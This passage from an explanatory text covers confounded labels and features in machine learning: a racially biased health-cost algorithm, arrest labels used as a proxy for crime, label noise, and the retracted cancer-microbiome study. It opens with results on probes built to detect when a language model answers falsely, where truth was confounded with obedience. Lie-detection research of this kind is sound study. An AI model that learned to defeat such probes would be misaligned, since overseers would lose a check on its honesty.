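| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes fell below chance when the instruction no longer revealed the answer. The next two remained accurate in that test but failed badly at separating truth from obedience. One of them used the same kind of balanced statements as Bürger's earlier work. Balancing had removed the confound with negation but not the one with obedience, because true answers in ordinary training data are usually also obedient.

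The new probe's training data add questions where the model is instructed to give the wrong answer. The data include both the right and the wrong answer to each of these questions, and the obedient one is labelled false. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The results with the characters are better evidence, since the training data contained no flat-earthers. But a true answer from a flat-earther is also disobedient and unlikely, so this test mostly checks for confounders the researchers had already removed.

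On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three confounder tests, but its AUC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instruction. Some other property must have confounded it, and the researchers don't know which.

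## Health costs used as a label for health need

The lie-detector probes mostly had correct labels but learned something that correlated with them. A model can also mislead when it learns exactly what its label records, if the label records the wrong quantity. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to identify the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year.

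Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had its scores for 2013 to 2015, along with medical records and insurance claims for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm uses a patient's claims from one year, including diagnoses, drugs and detailed costs, to predict the total cost of their care in the next. It does not use race as an input. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider everyone else in the top 45%.

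### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the threshold for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings showed that, at any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

To find out how this affected selection, the researchers simulated an algorithm without the gap. They compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the Black and White patients near the threshold were equally ill. The share of patients above the threshold who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

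The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so an auditor who compared its predictions with the cost label would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Cost was a poor measure of illness because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. This gap doesn't show in the overall averages, because Black patients had more conditions on average (1.90 against 1.20) and so a higher average cost ($8,442 against $7,540). Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have trouble getting transport or time off work, and that distrust of doctors and discrimination by them may also contribute.

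The count of chronic conditions has a similar weakness. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits. Some of their illnesses may therefore be missing from the records, in which case the true gap is larger than one condition.

### What an attribution would show

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year in group A and $1,500 in group B, and nobody's conditions change from year to year. Each patient then costs the same every year, so the best model predicts that this year's cost will equal last year's. A patient with four conditions costs $8,000 in group A and $6,000 in group B. If the average patient costs $5,000, last year's cost gets an attribution of +$3,000 for the patient in group A and +$1,000 for the patient in group B.

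Both attributions are exact and both predictions are correct, but the patients are equally ill. Adding the group as a feature wouldn't expose the problem. The group doesn't improve the prediction once last year's cost is known, so a model trained on both can ignore the group and give it an attribution of zero. Someone auditing the model for discrimination might take that zero as a sign that the model is fair.

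A more accurate attribution method can't reveal the problem with using cost as a label for health need, because it would still explain only the predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the algorithm's scores with health records that its label left out.

### Training on other labels

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data, again without race as an input, and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

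| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ only moderately in how much cost or illness they capture, but the share of Black patients almost doubles. That share is still well below the 46.5% in the simulation. One likely reason is that the simulation used the conditions patients actually had that year, which a model has to predict in advance.

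Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily account for the difference. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

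### When an extra feature makes the model worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model every available feature can make its predictions worse when the label is a proxy. Analysts often include every feature because they assume the model can ignore the useless ones. The paper's main example is software that predicts whether someone will commit another crime. The available label is whether the police arrest the person again, which also depends on how heavily they patrol the neighbourhood.

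If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from a heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes than the one from a lightly policed neighbourhood, because it takes fewer crimes to build up the same record there. But that person is also more likely to be arrested in future. Past arrests are a collider because they depend on both behaviour and policing.

A version of their simulation shows the size of the effect. Put every variable on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. Past offending affects future offending with a strength of 0.4, and offending and policing each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4. Policing has no effect on offending. The best linear predictions are

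future arrests = 0.08 × past arrests + 0.37 × policing

future offending = 0.19 × past arrests − 0.08 × policing

A model trained on arrests would give policing a large positive weight, and a faithful attribution would show that weight. The correct weight for predicting offending is slightly negative. Adding policing to a model that uses only past arrests reduces the mean squared error for arrests from 0.95 to 0.84, but raises it for offending from 0.98 to 1.14. The larger model therefore predicts offending less accurately than simply predicting the average for everyone, which would give an error of 1.

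Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general rule for a feature that enters the model linearly. The analyst should leave it out if, among people who are alike in the other features, it rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. The same holds if it is unrelated to the true outcome. But applying the rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome.

They also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the health-cost data. One model predicted cost from 150 features, including race, sex, age and past costs. The other used only the 128 features that described the patient's current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year.

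### Labels that are wrong at random

Other labels measure the right thing but contain mistakes. Suppose clerks record a fraction a of the true negatives as positive and a fraction b of the true positives as negative, at random. If the true rate is p, the recorded rate is

a(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = a + (1 − a − b)p

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the recorded rate is 0.1 + 0.7p. Two groups of patients with true risks of 10% and 40% have recorded rates of 17% and 38%, so the difference shrinks from 30 points to 21. If the model learns the recorded rates perfectly, every Shapley value on the probability scale also shrinks to 0.7 of its true size, because the 0.1 cancels when one prediction is subtracted from another. The Shapley values keep their signs and their order.

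The shrinkage is uneven on the log-odds scale. A rise in true risk from 1% to 10% multiplies the true odds by 11 but the recorded odds by only 1.7. A rise from 50% to 90% multiplies the true odds by 9 and the recorded odds by 3.3. Random mistakes can therefore make a feature that matters among low-risk patients rank below one that matters among high-risk patients.

### Errors that depend on a feature

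Suppose that 30% of the patients at each of two equally large sites have a disease. Staff at the first site miss 10% of the cases, and staff at the second miss 40%. The recorded rates are therefore 27% and 18%, with an average of 22.5%. In a model whose only input is the site, the first site has an attribution of +4.5 percentage points and the second −4.5, although the disease is equally common at both.

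Leaving out the site column doesn't necessarily help, because the model may infer the site from other features, as the pneumonia networks did from X-rays. The attributions to other features also change. For example, a ten-point difference in true risk between young and old patients appears as nine points at the first site and six at the second. Health costs have this kind of error, because they understate illness by an amount that depends on race and everything correlated with it.

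### Models that memorise mistakes

These formulas assume that a model learns only the average recorded rate, but a flexible model can also memorise individual errors. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes an experiment in which a network was trained to sort small photographs into two categories, and each training label had a 20% chance of being flipped. The network's agreement with the flipped labels first fell and then rose to 100%, which suggests that it first learned the pattern most images shared and later memorised the exceptions. On new images, it remained less accurate than the same network trained without flipped labels.

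When a model memorises its training data, irrelevant features can appear useful. *LLpowershap* considers a training case with a wrong label and a new case with identical features and the right label. An overfitted model may use an irrelevant feature to reproduce the wrong label. If we use Shapley values to divide up the model's error instead of its prediction, that feature appears to reduce the error on the training case and increase it on the new one. Computing these values on new data can therefore reveal the problem, but only if the new labels don't contain the same mistakes. New patients from the two sites above wouldn't meet this condition, because their labels would have the same pattern of missed cases.

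The effect of noise also depends on the explanation method. In simulations with decision trees, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that noise lowered the importance of the two relevant features under every method tested. Tree interpreter, which follows a prediction through the tree's branches, was the most sensitive to noise, and LIME was among the least. An analyst could not correct for the noise by dividing every score by a single factor such as 0.7.

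When a and b are both 0.5, the labels carry no information, so the best prediction is the same for everyone and every feature should get a score of zero. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which real networks can memorise, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), most methods produced very similar-looking maps of a handwritten zero in both cases, though some numerical measures differed. A sensible-looking map is therefore poor evidence that the labels were right.

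### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated label error rates in ten widely used test sets. They flagged examples where a model's prediction suggested the label was wrong, and showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels failed this check. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the test sets, and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick drawings. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it was almost 6%.

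Most of these errors were systematic. People are more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player, and a model can learn this pattern of mistakes. On the mislabelled images, larger networks predicted the original wrong label more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected label less often.

The rates are lower bounds because nobody checked the unflagged examples. Penquitt, Klees and Kondermann (2025) found in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* that even the best detection methods missed up to 66% of the label errors in pictures with several marked objects.

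A more recent audit, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), looked at images that models get wrong. Label errors should be common among these. If 6% of all labels are wrong, and a model disagrees with 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones, then 36% of its apparent mistakes are label errors. The audit combined the calls of two judges with one person's blind check of 200 images from each of two sources. It estimated the share of wrong labels as

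(q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where q is the share of labels that the judges flagged, TPR is the share of wrong labels they catch, and FPR is the share of correct labels they flag by mistake. This is the earlier formula for random errors solved for p, with a = FPR and b = 1 − TPR.

On one part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, the judges caught 65% of the wrong labels and flagged essentially none of the correct ones. An estimated 47% of the labels were wrong. On ImageNet-A, another collection, the judges caught only 7% of the wrong labels and flagged 1% of the correct ones. The formula for estimating the share of wrong labels divides by the difference between these two rates, 0.06, so one extra flag per hundred images would raise the estimate by about 17 percentage points.

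Some examples have no single right answer. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), experts rechecked 200 labels from each of four image collections. They found clear mistakes, and the new labels also record uncertainty. One vehicle in a set of street scenes is now labelled 69% van, 8% truck and 22% impossible to tell.

### Checking labels by group

An overall error rate doesn't show whether the errors depend on a feature. If an expert re-examined 500 randomly chosen patients at each of the two sites above, about 150 at each site would have the disease. About 15 of those cases would be missing from the records at the first site and 60 at the second. Chance would typically move the difference between the two miss rates by only about five points, so the 30-point gap would be obvious. Dividing each site's recorded rate by the share of its cases that are recorded (27% by 0.9 and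 18% by 0.6) gives the true rate of 30% at both.

An auditor who pooled the sites would conclude that the records miss 25% of cases. Correcting both sites' rates by that figure gives 36% and 24%, which makes the false difference larger. The expert also has to re-examine patients recorded as healthy, because the missed cases are among them.

Checking the most suspicious labels saves work when the goal is to clean the data. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) ranks training examples by how much they seem to harm predictions on a trusted set. Its experiments used 45,000 small photographs, with 5% to 40% of the labels wrong at random, and a trusted set of another 5,000. The ranking's success at finding errors depended on how the researchers defined an example's influence. Because such a ranking deliberately selects suspicious cases, it can't replace a random sample for estimating error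 rates.

A proxy label can mislead even when it is recorded correctly, so checking it requires comparing several measures of the same thing. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method for this to the health-cost data, comparing total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions by race in only 1,024 patients. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) adds a measure the algorithm should not predict, such as race or a different outcome. An algorithm can perform well on an acceptable proxy and still be highly predictive of an unacceptable one.

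Relabelling a sample isn't possible when nobody can observe the true outcome. Police records, for example, will never list every crime. For such cases, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends testing whether a conclusion survives different plausible assumptions about the link between the proxy and the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did this with 25,918 felony arrests in an American county, by simulating future crimes under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved the predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and worsened them if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

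### When a proxy label is good enough

A strong correlation with the true outcome is not enough to justify a proxy. Health costs correlate strongly with illness, but *proxymate* (2026) warns that estimates based on a well-correlated proxy can still be systematically wrong. It also asks whether the cases used to check the proxy represent the population, and whether the relation between the proxy and the true outcome holds in other settings.

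In the best case, a proxy equals the true outcome plus random noise that is unrelated to both the features and the outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra features then generally improve predictions of the true outcome, as the usual advice assumes. Analysts can use a random sample with better labels to test whether the errors are unrelated to the features, at least for the groups they think to compare.

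Whether a label is a proxy depends on the decision. An insurer that wants to know next year's spending should predict cost, and the health-cost algorithm did that well. Extra care should go to the patients it would help most, so even a perfect count of chronic conditions would be a proxy for that decision. Health systems assume that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. They could test this by giving some places by lottery and comparing the benefit for patients with different levels of need.

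## Cancer microbes: a signal created by data processing

The health-cost algorithm's problem was its label, but a well-known study of microbes in cancer had faulty features. The faults arose after data collection, while the researchers were turning DNA sequences into a table that a model could use. The study's labels were right, because the archive recorded which cancer each patient had.

Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues published the study in *Nature* in 2020. They used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American archive of DNA and RNA sequences from tumours, nearby normal tissue and blood. Sequencing produces short fragments called reads, and almost all the reads from a tumour are human. The researchers set aside the reads that matched the human genome and counted how many of the rest matched each of 1,993 genera (groups of related species) of bacteria, viruses and other microbes.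 They then trained models to recognise cancers from these counts.

The study covered 17,625 samples from 33 types of cancer. According to *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023), it reported a distinctive microbial signature for 32 of them, and most of its models were 95% to 100% accurate. It also reported signatures in patients' blood for 20 types, which suggested a new kind of blood test. According to Retraction Watch, the study had been cited 610 times and was key to the founding of a company, Micronoma.

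High accuracy is easy to reach for a rare cancer. Only 79 of about 18,100 samples in the archive came from adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, so a program that never predicted this cancer would be right 99.6% of the time. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, pointed out that only five of the 33 models trained on the most strictly filtered data were significantly more accurate than a program of this kind. The adrenocortical model, one of the five, found 96% of the adrenocortical tumours, and 71% of the samples it flagged were adrenocortical.

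### Human DNA counted as bacteria

Three things combined to put human DNA in the bacterial counts. First, the filter let human reads through. A human read can fail to match the reference genome because it contains sequencing errors or a tumour's mutations, or comes from a region that older reference genomes lack. Gihawi and colleagues compared the supposedly non-human reads from bladder, breast, and head and neck cancers with a newer, complete human genome and found another 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample.

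Second, many bacterial genomes in public databases are unfinished drafts, and some contain human DNA from the people or laboratories handling the bacteria. Third, the database that Poore's group searched contained 59,974 microbial genomes but no human genome. The search program, Kraken, looks for exact matches of at least 31 letters of DNA. When a leftover human read matched human DNA inside a draft bacterial genome, Kraken had no human genome to assign it to, so it counted the read as bacterial.

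*Streptococcus* was the most abundant genus in the original bladder cancer data, with an average of 560,000 reads per sample. In the reanalysis, the same samples had an average of 36. To find out where the extra reads came from, Gihawi and colleagues searched the 12 million unmatched reads from one bladder tumour against several databases. They did the same for *Waddlia*, another genus of bacteria.

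| Database | *Streptococcus* matches | *Waddlia* matches |
|---|---|---|
| All available genomes of that genus, including drafts | 1,434,287 | 197,811 |
| The same genomes plus the human genome | 10,792 | 174 |
| Finished microbial genomes plus the human genome | 1 | 0 |

Adding the human genome removed more than 99% of the matches for both genera. In the first row, 98.1% of the reads labelled *Streptococcus* and 98.9% of those labelled *Waddlia* also matched human DNA. The original study had reported 327,985 *Streptococcus* reads and 20,673 *Waddlia* reads for this tumour.

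A very small amount of human DNA in a bacterial genome can have this effect. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual contaminants are repeats, sequences that occur many times in every human genome. If a bacterial genome contains just one repeat, tens or even hundreds of thousands of human reads from a single sample can be wrongly matched to it. When Ge and colleagues checked the original counts against 4,550 samples, half of the counts were at least 56 times too high.

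An attribution for *Streptococcus* in such a model would mostly reflect leftover human DNA mislabeled as bacterial. But this error doesn't easily explain how the models could tell cancers apart. If human reads were mislabeled at the same rate in every cancer, the bacterial counts would be wrong and wouldn't help predict the cancer type.

### A shrimp virus as the top feature

The most important feature in the adrenocortical model was *Hepandensovirus*, a genus of viruses that infects shrimp and other crustaceans. Its importance score was 9,431, compared with 973 for the next feature. In the raw data, only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from this virus. That sample had two reads and wasn't adrenocortical.

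But the models used normalised values instead of the raw counts. Samples came from many hospitals and sequencing centres, so the researchers adjusted the data to remove technical differences between sources. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical samples had the same value for the virus, 3.078874655. Only 77 samples of other kinds had a value that low or lower.

A single threshold therefore picks out adrenocortical cancer. Gihawi and colleagues print the rule as "greater than 3.078874655", but the sign must be the wrong way round, because their count of 77 refers to values at or below the threshold and their figure enlarges the lowest values to show the adrenocortical samples. A "greater than" rule would miss all 71 samples and flag nearly everything else. With the sign corrected, the rule finds 90% of the adrenocortical samples and wrongly flags 0.4% of the others.

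If this rule were the whole model, the predicted chance of adrenocortical cancer for a sample at or below the threshold would be 48%, because 71 of the 148 such samples are adrenocortical. The average prediction would be 0.4%, the cancer's share of all samples. The virus would therefore get an attribution of about +47.5 percentage points for a patient who has no trace of it.

That attribution is faithful, and so was the original importance score, because the model did rely on the *Hepandensovirus* column and changing its values would have changed the predictions. The score misled only people who took the column's name to mean that someone had found the virus.

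In their reply to an early version of the criticism, the original researchers argued that the adrenocortical values differed from the others by only 0.006. But the model is built from decision trees, which split data only by whether a value is above or below a threshold, so a gap of 0.006 is as useful as a gap of 6.

### How the odd names raised the alarm

The critics became suspicious because many of the top features made no biological sense. The leading feature was a bacterium from marine algae for bladder cancer, a grapevine virus for cervical cancer, and a microbe from seafloor hydrothermal vents for prostate cancer. Doctors had likewise caught the asthma rule in the pneumonia data because it made no medical sense.

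Implausible genera are a reason to check the data, but they were not a fatal flaw by themselves, according to Gihawi and colleagues, who traced the values before drawing a conclusion. Plausible genera can also mislead. The top feature for liver cancer was the genus that includes hepatitis B, a known cause of the disease, yet that model was no more accurate than always predicting "no". If normalisation had marked adrenocortical samples in the column of a common gut bacterium, the importance score would have been just as misleading about the patients, and researchers might have gone on to study that bacterium.

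### Accurate models from empty columns

One marked virus could be an exception, so Gihawi and colleagues tested whether normalisation had created a signal elsewhere in the data. They selected 170 rare genera and 16,567 samples from the raw table so that every remaining count was zero. No program can learn anything from these zeros. They then replaced each zero with the value that the original study's normalisation had given it. The most strictly filtered version of the data included 66 of these genera, and the researchers kept the 12,803 samples from primary tumours.

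They ran the original study's own code on this table to train a model for each of 32 cancers. The median model found 94% of the samples with its cancer and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Fourteen of the 32 models did at least as well as the published models for the same cancers. Since the raw counts were all zero, the information about cancer type must have come from the normalisation.

The test shows that normalisation alone was enough to produce accurate models. It does not show whether the raw counts of other genera also contained real information about cancers, and the original researchers based much of their defence on the possibility that they did.

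### How normalisation can add a label

The original study normalised its data in two steps. The first, Voom, was designed for measuring the activity of one organism's genes, most of which are active to some degree. It turns zeros into other numbers, so a microbe that is absent from every sample can have values that differ between samples. The second, supervised normalisation, estimates how much each technical factor, such as the sequencing centre, shifts the values. It then removes that shift while preserving any difference linked to a variable the analyst chooses to protect.

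Protecting a variable, which means telling the software to preserve its differences during correction, is risky when the variable is unevenly spread across laboratories. Suppose a genus has nothing to do with cancer. Laboratory 1 has 50 samples, all from cancer A, and its equipment gives an average value of 10. Laboratory 2's equipment gives lower values. Its 30 samples from cancer B average 4, and its six from cancer A happen to average 4.5. An analyst tells the software to remove the difference between laboratories and keep the difference between cancers. Only laboratory 2 has both cancers, so the software uses the gap of 0.5 there as its estimate of the difference between them. It then lowers all the values from laboratory 1 by 5.5 to match the six samples. Now all 56 samples of cancer A average 4.5 and all 30 of cancer B average 4, so a chance difference in six samples appears across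 all 86. If something similar happens in hundreds of genera, a model can add up the small differences.

*Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023), an independent analysis published as a blog post, shows this by simulating 200 samples in four batches, with up to 500 species and two made-up diseases with no real difference between them. Normalisation added no obvious signal when the diseases were spread at random over the batches. But when two batches contained only the first disease and the other two mostly the second, the normalised samples clustered by disease.

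The original researchers had a good reply to this. They had protected the sample type (tumour, normal tissue or blood), not the cancer type, and the blog post now includes a correction on this point. Normalisation therefore did not use the cancer-type labels that the adrenocortical model had to predict.

But the study's other models had to predict sample type itself when they separated tumours from normal tissue. In one kidney cancer, the top feature was a genus with no reads in 85 of the 92 samples and a single read in each of the other seven. After normalisation, the ranges of values for tumours and normal tissue barely overlapped. In head and neck cancer, all 906 samples had zero reads for the top virus, yet normalisation gave nearly all the normal samples lower values than the tumours. One would expect these results if the protected variable had leaked into the data.

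Information about cancer type could have leaked by a less direct route. Some hospitals and sequencing centres supplied mainly certain cancers, so an adjustment that depends on the source can act as a marker for the cancer. Gihawi and colleagues don't know exactly which step went wrong. Sepich-Poore (the Poore of the original study), McDonald and colleagues (2024) later defended the study in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They accept that centres and hospitals were unevenly spread across cancers and that this kind of leak is theoretically possible, but consider it unimportant in practice.

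### The original researchers' defence

Their main evidence comes from models trained on samples from one sequencing centre at a time, once with raw counts and once with normalised values. The two versions were about equally accurate and relied on similar genera. They argue that if normalisation had created the signal, the models trained on raw counts should have been less accurate.

This suggests that normalisation was not the only source of the models' accuracy, but it doesn't show that the rest came from microbes in tumours, because samples sequenced at one centre still came from different hospitals. It also doesn't explain why models trained on empty columns, using samples from all the centres, were accurate.

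Sepich-Poore and colleagues searched their old database for human DNA and found some in only 583 of 59,963 genomes, or about 1%. Removing every affected genus barely changed the models' accuracy. They attribute the reanalysis's lower counts to filtering with the complete human genome sequence, which didn't exist when they did the original work. That is a fair defence of their filtering, but not of leaving the human genome out of the database. The old counts were still wrong, and their own estimate of the microbial share of reads fell from 2.5% in the 2020 study to 0.08% in a later one.

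A low error rate can still be too high when real microbes are so scarce. Sepich-Poore and colleagues simulated human reads and ran them through a second search method that the original study had used as a check, which classified only 0.003% of them as microbial. But the head and neck samples in the reanalysis averaged about 775 million reads each, so this rate would produce roughly 23,000 false microbial reads in an average sample. By comparison, the 20 most common genera in the reanalysis of bladder cancer each averaged between 10 and 447 reads per sample.

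Finally, they reran the whole study with better filters, including the critics' method, and could still tell cancers apart. With the critics' method, a model that had to choose among all the cancer types reached an average balanced accuracy of 83%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of tumours of a given type that the model recognises and the share of other tumours that it correctly rejects, so guessing would score 50%. This is their strongest result because it avoids both the old counts and the old normalisation, but it still relies on the same samples from the same hospitals.

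Microbes can also get into samples from skin, laboratory chemicals or equipment. This problem is separate from human DNA in a database, and a better filter for human reads doesn't fix it. Dohlman, Arguijo Mendoza and colleagues found that contaminants in The Cancer Genome Atlas differ by sequencing centre. Genuine bacterial DNA could therefore show where a sample was sequenced, much as the metal letters on X-rays showed which hospital they came from.

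The blog post tried to remove these influences from the original raw counts. It used normal tissue from the same cancer type and centre to identify background microbes, then adjusted for the hospital. The analysis started with 1,809 tumours of 16 types, and its model identified the correct cancer type only 6% of the time. Always guessing the most common type would have been right 11% of the time. This is weaker evidence against a real signal than it seems, because tumour bacteria may also live in the neighbouring normal tissue, and where a hospital supplied only one type of cancer, adjusting for the hospital also removes that cancer's real signal.

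### Retraction and newer data

*Nature* retracted the original paper on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. The notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch, says that expert reviewers examined the criticism and the replies, and that some findings were affected and the corresponding conclusions "are no longer supported".

By then, more than a dozen other studies had used the same data. In one, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin had predicted patients' survival and response to drugs from the normalised values. They reran their analysis with an updated method, could not reproduce their results and withdrew the paper, as they explain in their *Retraction Note* (2025).

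Ge and colleagues, who are among the critics, have since searched all 5,734 whole genomes in the archive, from 25 types of cancer. They found no evidence of a microbial community in any of them, but they did find individual microbes known to cause cancer. In cervical cancer, 50 of 64 tumour samples had more than 1,000 reads from human papillomavirus, which causes most cases of the disease. Only one of the 66 samples without tumour had more than 1,000 reads from the main strain.

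The best new evidence comes from the 100,000 Genomes Project in Britain, which sequenced tumours from different patients. The differences between batches were much smaller, so researchers could use the data without batch correction. *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer* (Gihawi, Wood, Clark and colleagues, 2025) examined 8,908 of the project's patients with 22 types of cancer and found clearly distinct microbial communities only in colorectal tumours.

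Dohlman, Mjelle and colleagues (2026), in *Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome*, used 16,369 tumour genomes from the same project. They first tested their filter on artificial mixtures with a known composition. On a mixture of purely human reads, filtering common before 2022 left 5 million reads that appeared non-human, while theirs left none. They also mixed real DNA in the laboratory and found skin bacteria in nearly all the samples despite sterile handling. To remove such contaminants from the patients' data, they looked for species about equally common in every type of cancer.

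After this cleaning, most cancers had no more microbial DNA than the background level. Tumours of the mouth and digestive tract had real communities of bacteria, fungi and other microbes, which varied with the tumour's location. These two studies both used the 100,000 Genomes Project, so they support each other less than studies of separate groups of patients would. They agree with Poore's group that some cancers have their own microbes, but these are mostly cancers of organs where microbes normally live. That is a much narrower finding than microbial signatures for 32 of 33 cancer types.

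Researchers still disagree about the older archive. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the newer microbe counts from Sepich-Poore's group with those from Ge's. For about 20 of 24 cancers, the two groups' profiles of the same cancer resembled each other more than they resembled profiles of other cancers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the signatures are biological and not artefacts of processing. The comparison makes it less likely that one group's software created the signatures, but both groups analysed the same archive, so contamination in the samples would appear in both profiles.

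Agreement between two methods is also weaker evidence than agreement with a separate measurement. Ma and colleagues compared both sets of counts with clinical tests. Both sets detected papillomavirus well but were poor at detecting hepatitis B in liver cancer and the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer. *Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance* compared the results of the retracted study's method for mouth tumours with those of a laboratory technique that sequences a bacterial gene. The correlation was −0.03, compared with 0.73 for another computational method, PathSeq.

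### Tracing a feature back to its source

The critics found the fault in the *Hepandensovirus* data by tracing one important feature from its score back to its normalised values and then to its raw counts. Anyone can do this for a model's top few features if the earlier versions of the data still exist. The critics could do it because Poore's group had published its raw and normalised tables along with its code. A reader with only the normalised table would have seen a number for the virus in every sample and could not have known that almost all of those numbers were originally zero.

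Sometimes the raw count is also wrong, and finding the error requires checking the reads themselves. A later study of fungi in cancer, which shared some authors with Poore's, reported 656,503 reads from the fungus *Trichosporon asahii* in one sample of normal lung tissue. Ge and colleagues compared all of that sample's reads with the fungus's genome and found over 54 million matches. But 99.99% of them fell on the same stretch of 80 letters, whereas DNA from a real fungus would match all over its genome. Most of that stretch was an artificial sequence that laboratories use to prepare DNA for sequencing, which had been left in the published fungal genome by mistake.

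### Processing inside the training split

The test on empty columns can reveal a leak after it has happened, but splitting the samples into training and test sets before normalising them can prevent some leaks. Poore's group normalised all 17,625 samples together and trained models on the resulting table. Setting some of those samples aside afterwards doesn't make a fair test, because normalisation has already used information about them, including whether each was a tumour. It is safer to estimate every adjustment from the training samples alone and then apply the adjustments unchanged to the test samples.

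Working in this order would have exposed the problem with the models that separate tumours from normal tissue. Normalisation that protects the sample type requires the analyst to enter each sample's type, but a new patient's sample type is unknown because it is what the model has to predict.

This order doesn't remove every leak. In the example with two laboratories, suppose the analyst estimates the shift of 5.5 from the training samples and applies it to new ones. New samples from laboratory 1 still end up at 4.5, and those from laboratory 2 at 4. If laboratory 1 still handles only cancer A, this false difference will also predict the cancer type in the test set. A test on samples from a third laboratory, with both cancers, would reveal the error.

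## Ice cream and drownings: adjusting for a badly measured confounder

In the diligence example, adding a record of the students' diligence to the data eliminated the false attribution to their Portuguese scores. That worked because the record was exact. A real school would have to rely on teachers' impressions of who works hard, and a hospital that wants to adjust for depression usually has only a questionnaire. Adjusting for a poor record removes only part of the confounding. The rest is easy to miss because the confounder appears in the list of features.

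*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd example. On hot days people buy more ice cream, and more people swim, so more die in swimming pools. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated 120 summer days on which temperature was the only link between ice cream sales and pool deaths. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. After they adjusted for the recorded temperature, the correlation was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

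The researchers then replaced the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot the day felt, on a seven-point scale. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, which is fairly typical of a single question in psychology and means that 40% of their variation reflected the real temperature and the rest was noise. Adjusting for the ratings lowered the correlation only to 0.33, and the link was still statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the link was falsely significant in 92% of the runs, compared with the 5% expected from a sound test.

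### How much of the false effect remains

The school example shows where the leftover comes from. As before, the Portuguese score is X = Z + e and the maths score is Y = 2Z, where Z is diligence and e is a gift for languages, each with variance 1. The school now has a noisy record of diligence, W = Z + u, where u is independent noise with variance v. A linear model predicts Y as aX + bW, and least squares requires

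2a + b = 2

a + (1 + v)b = 2

The solution is
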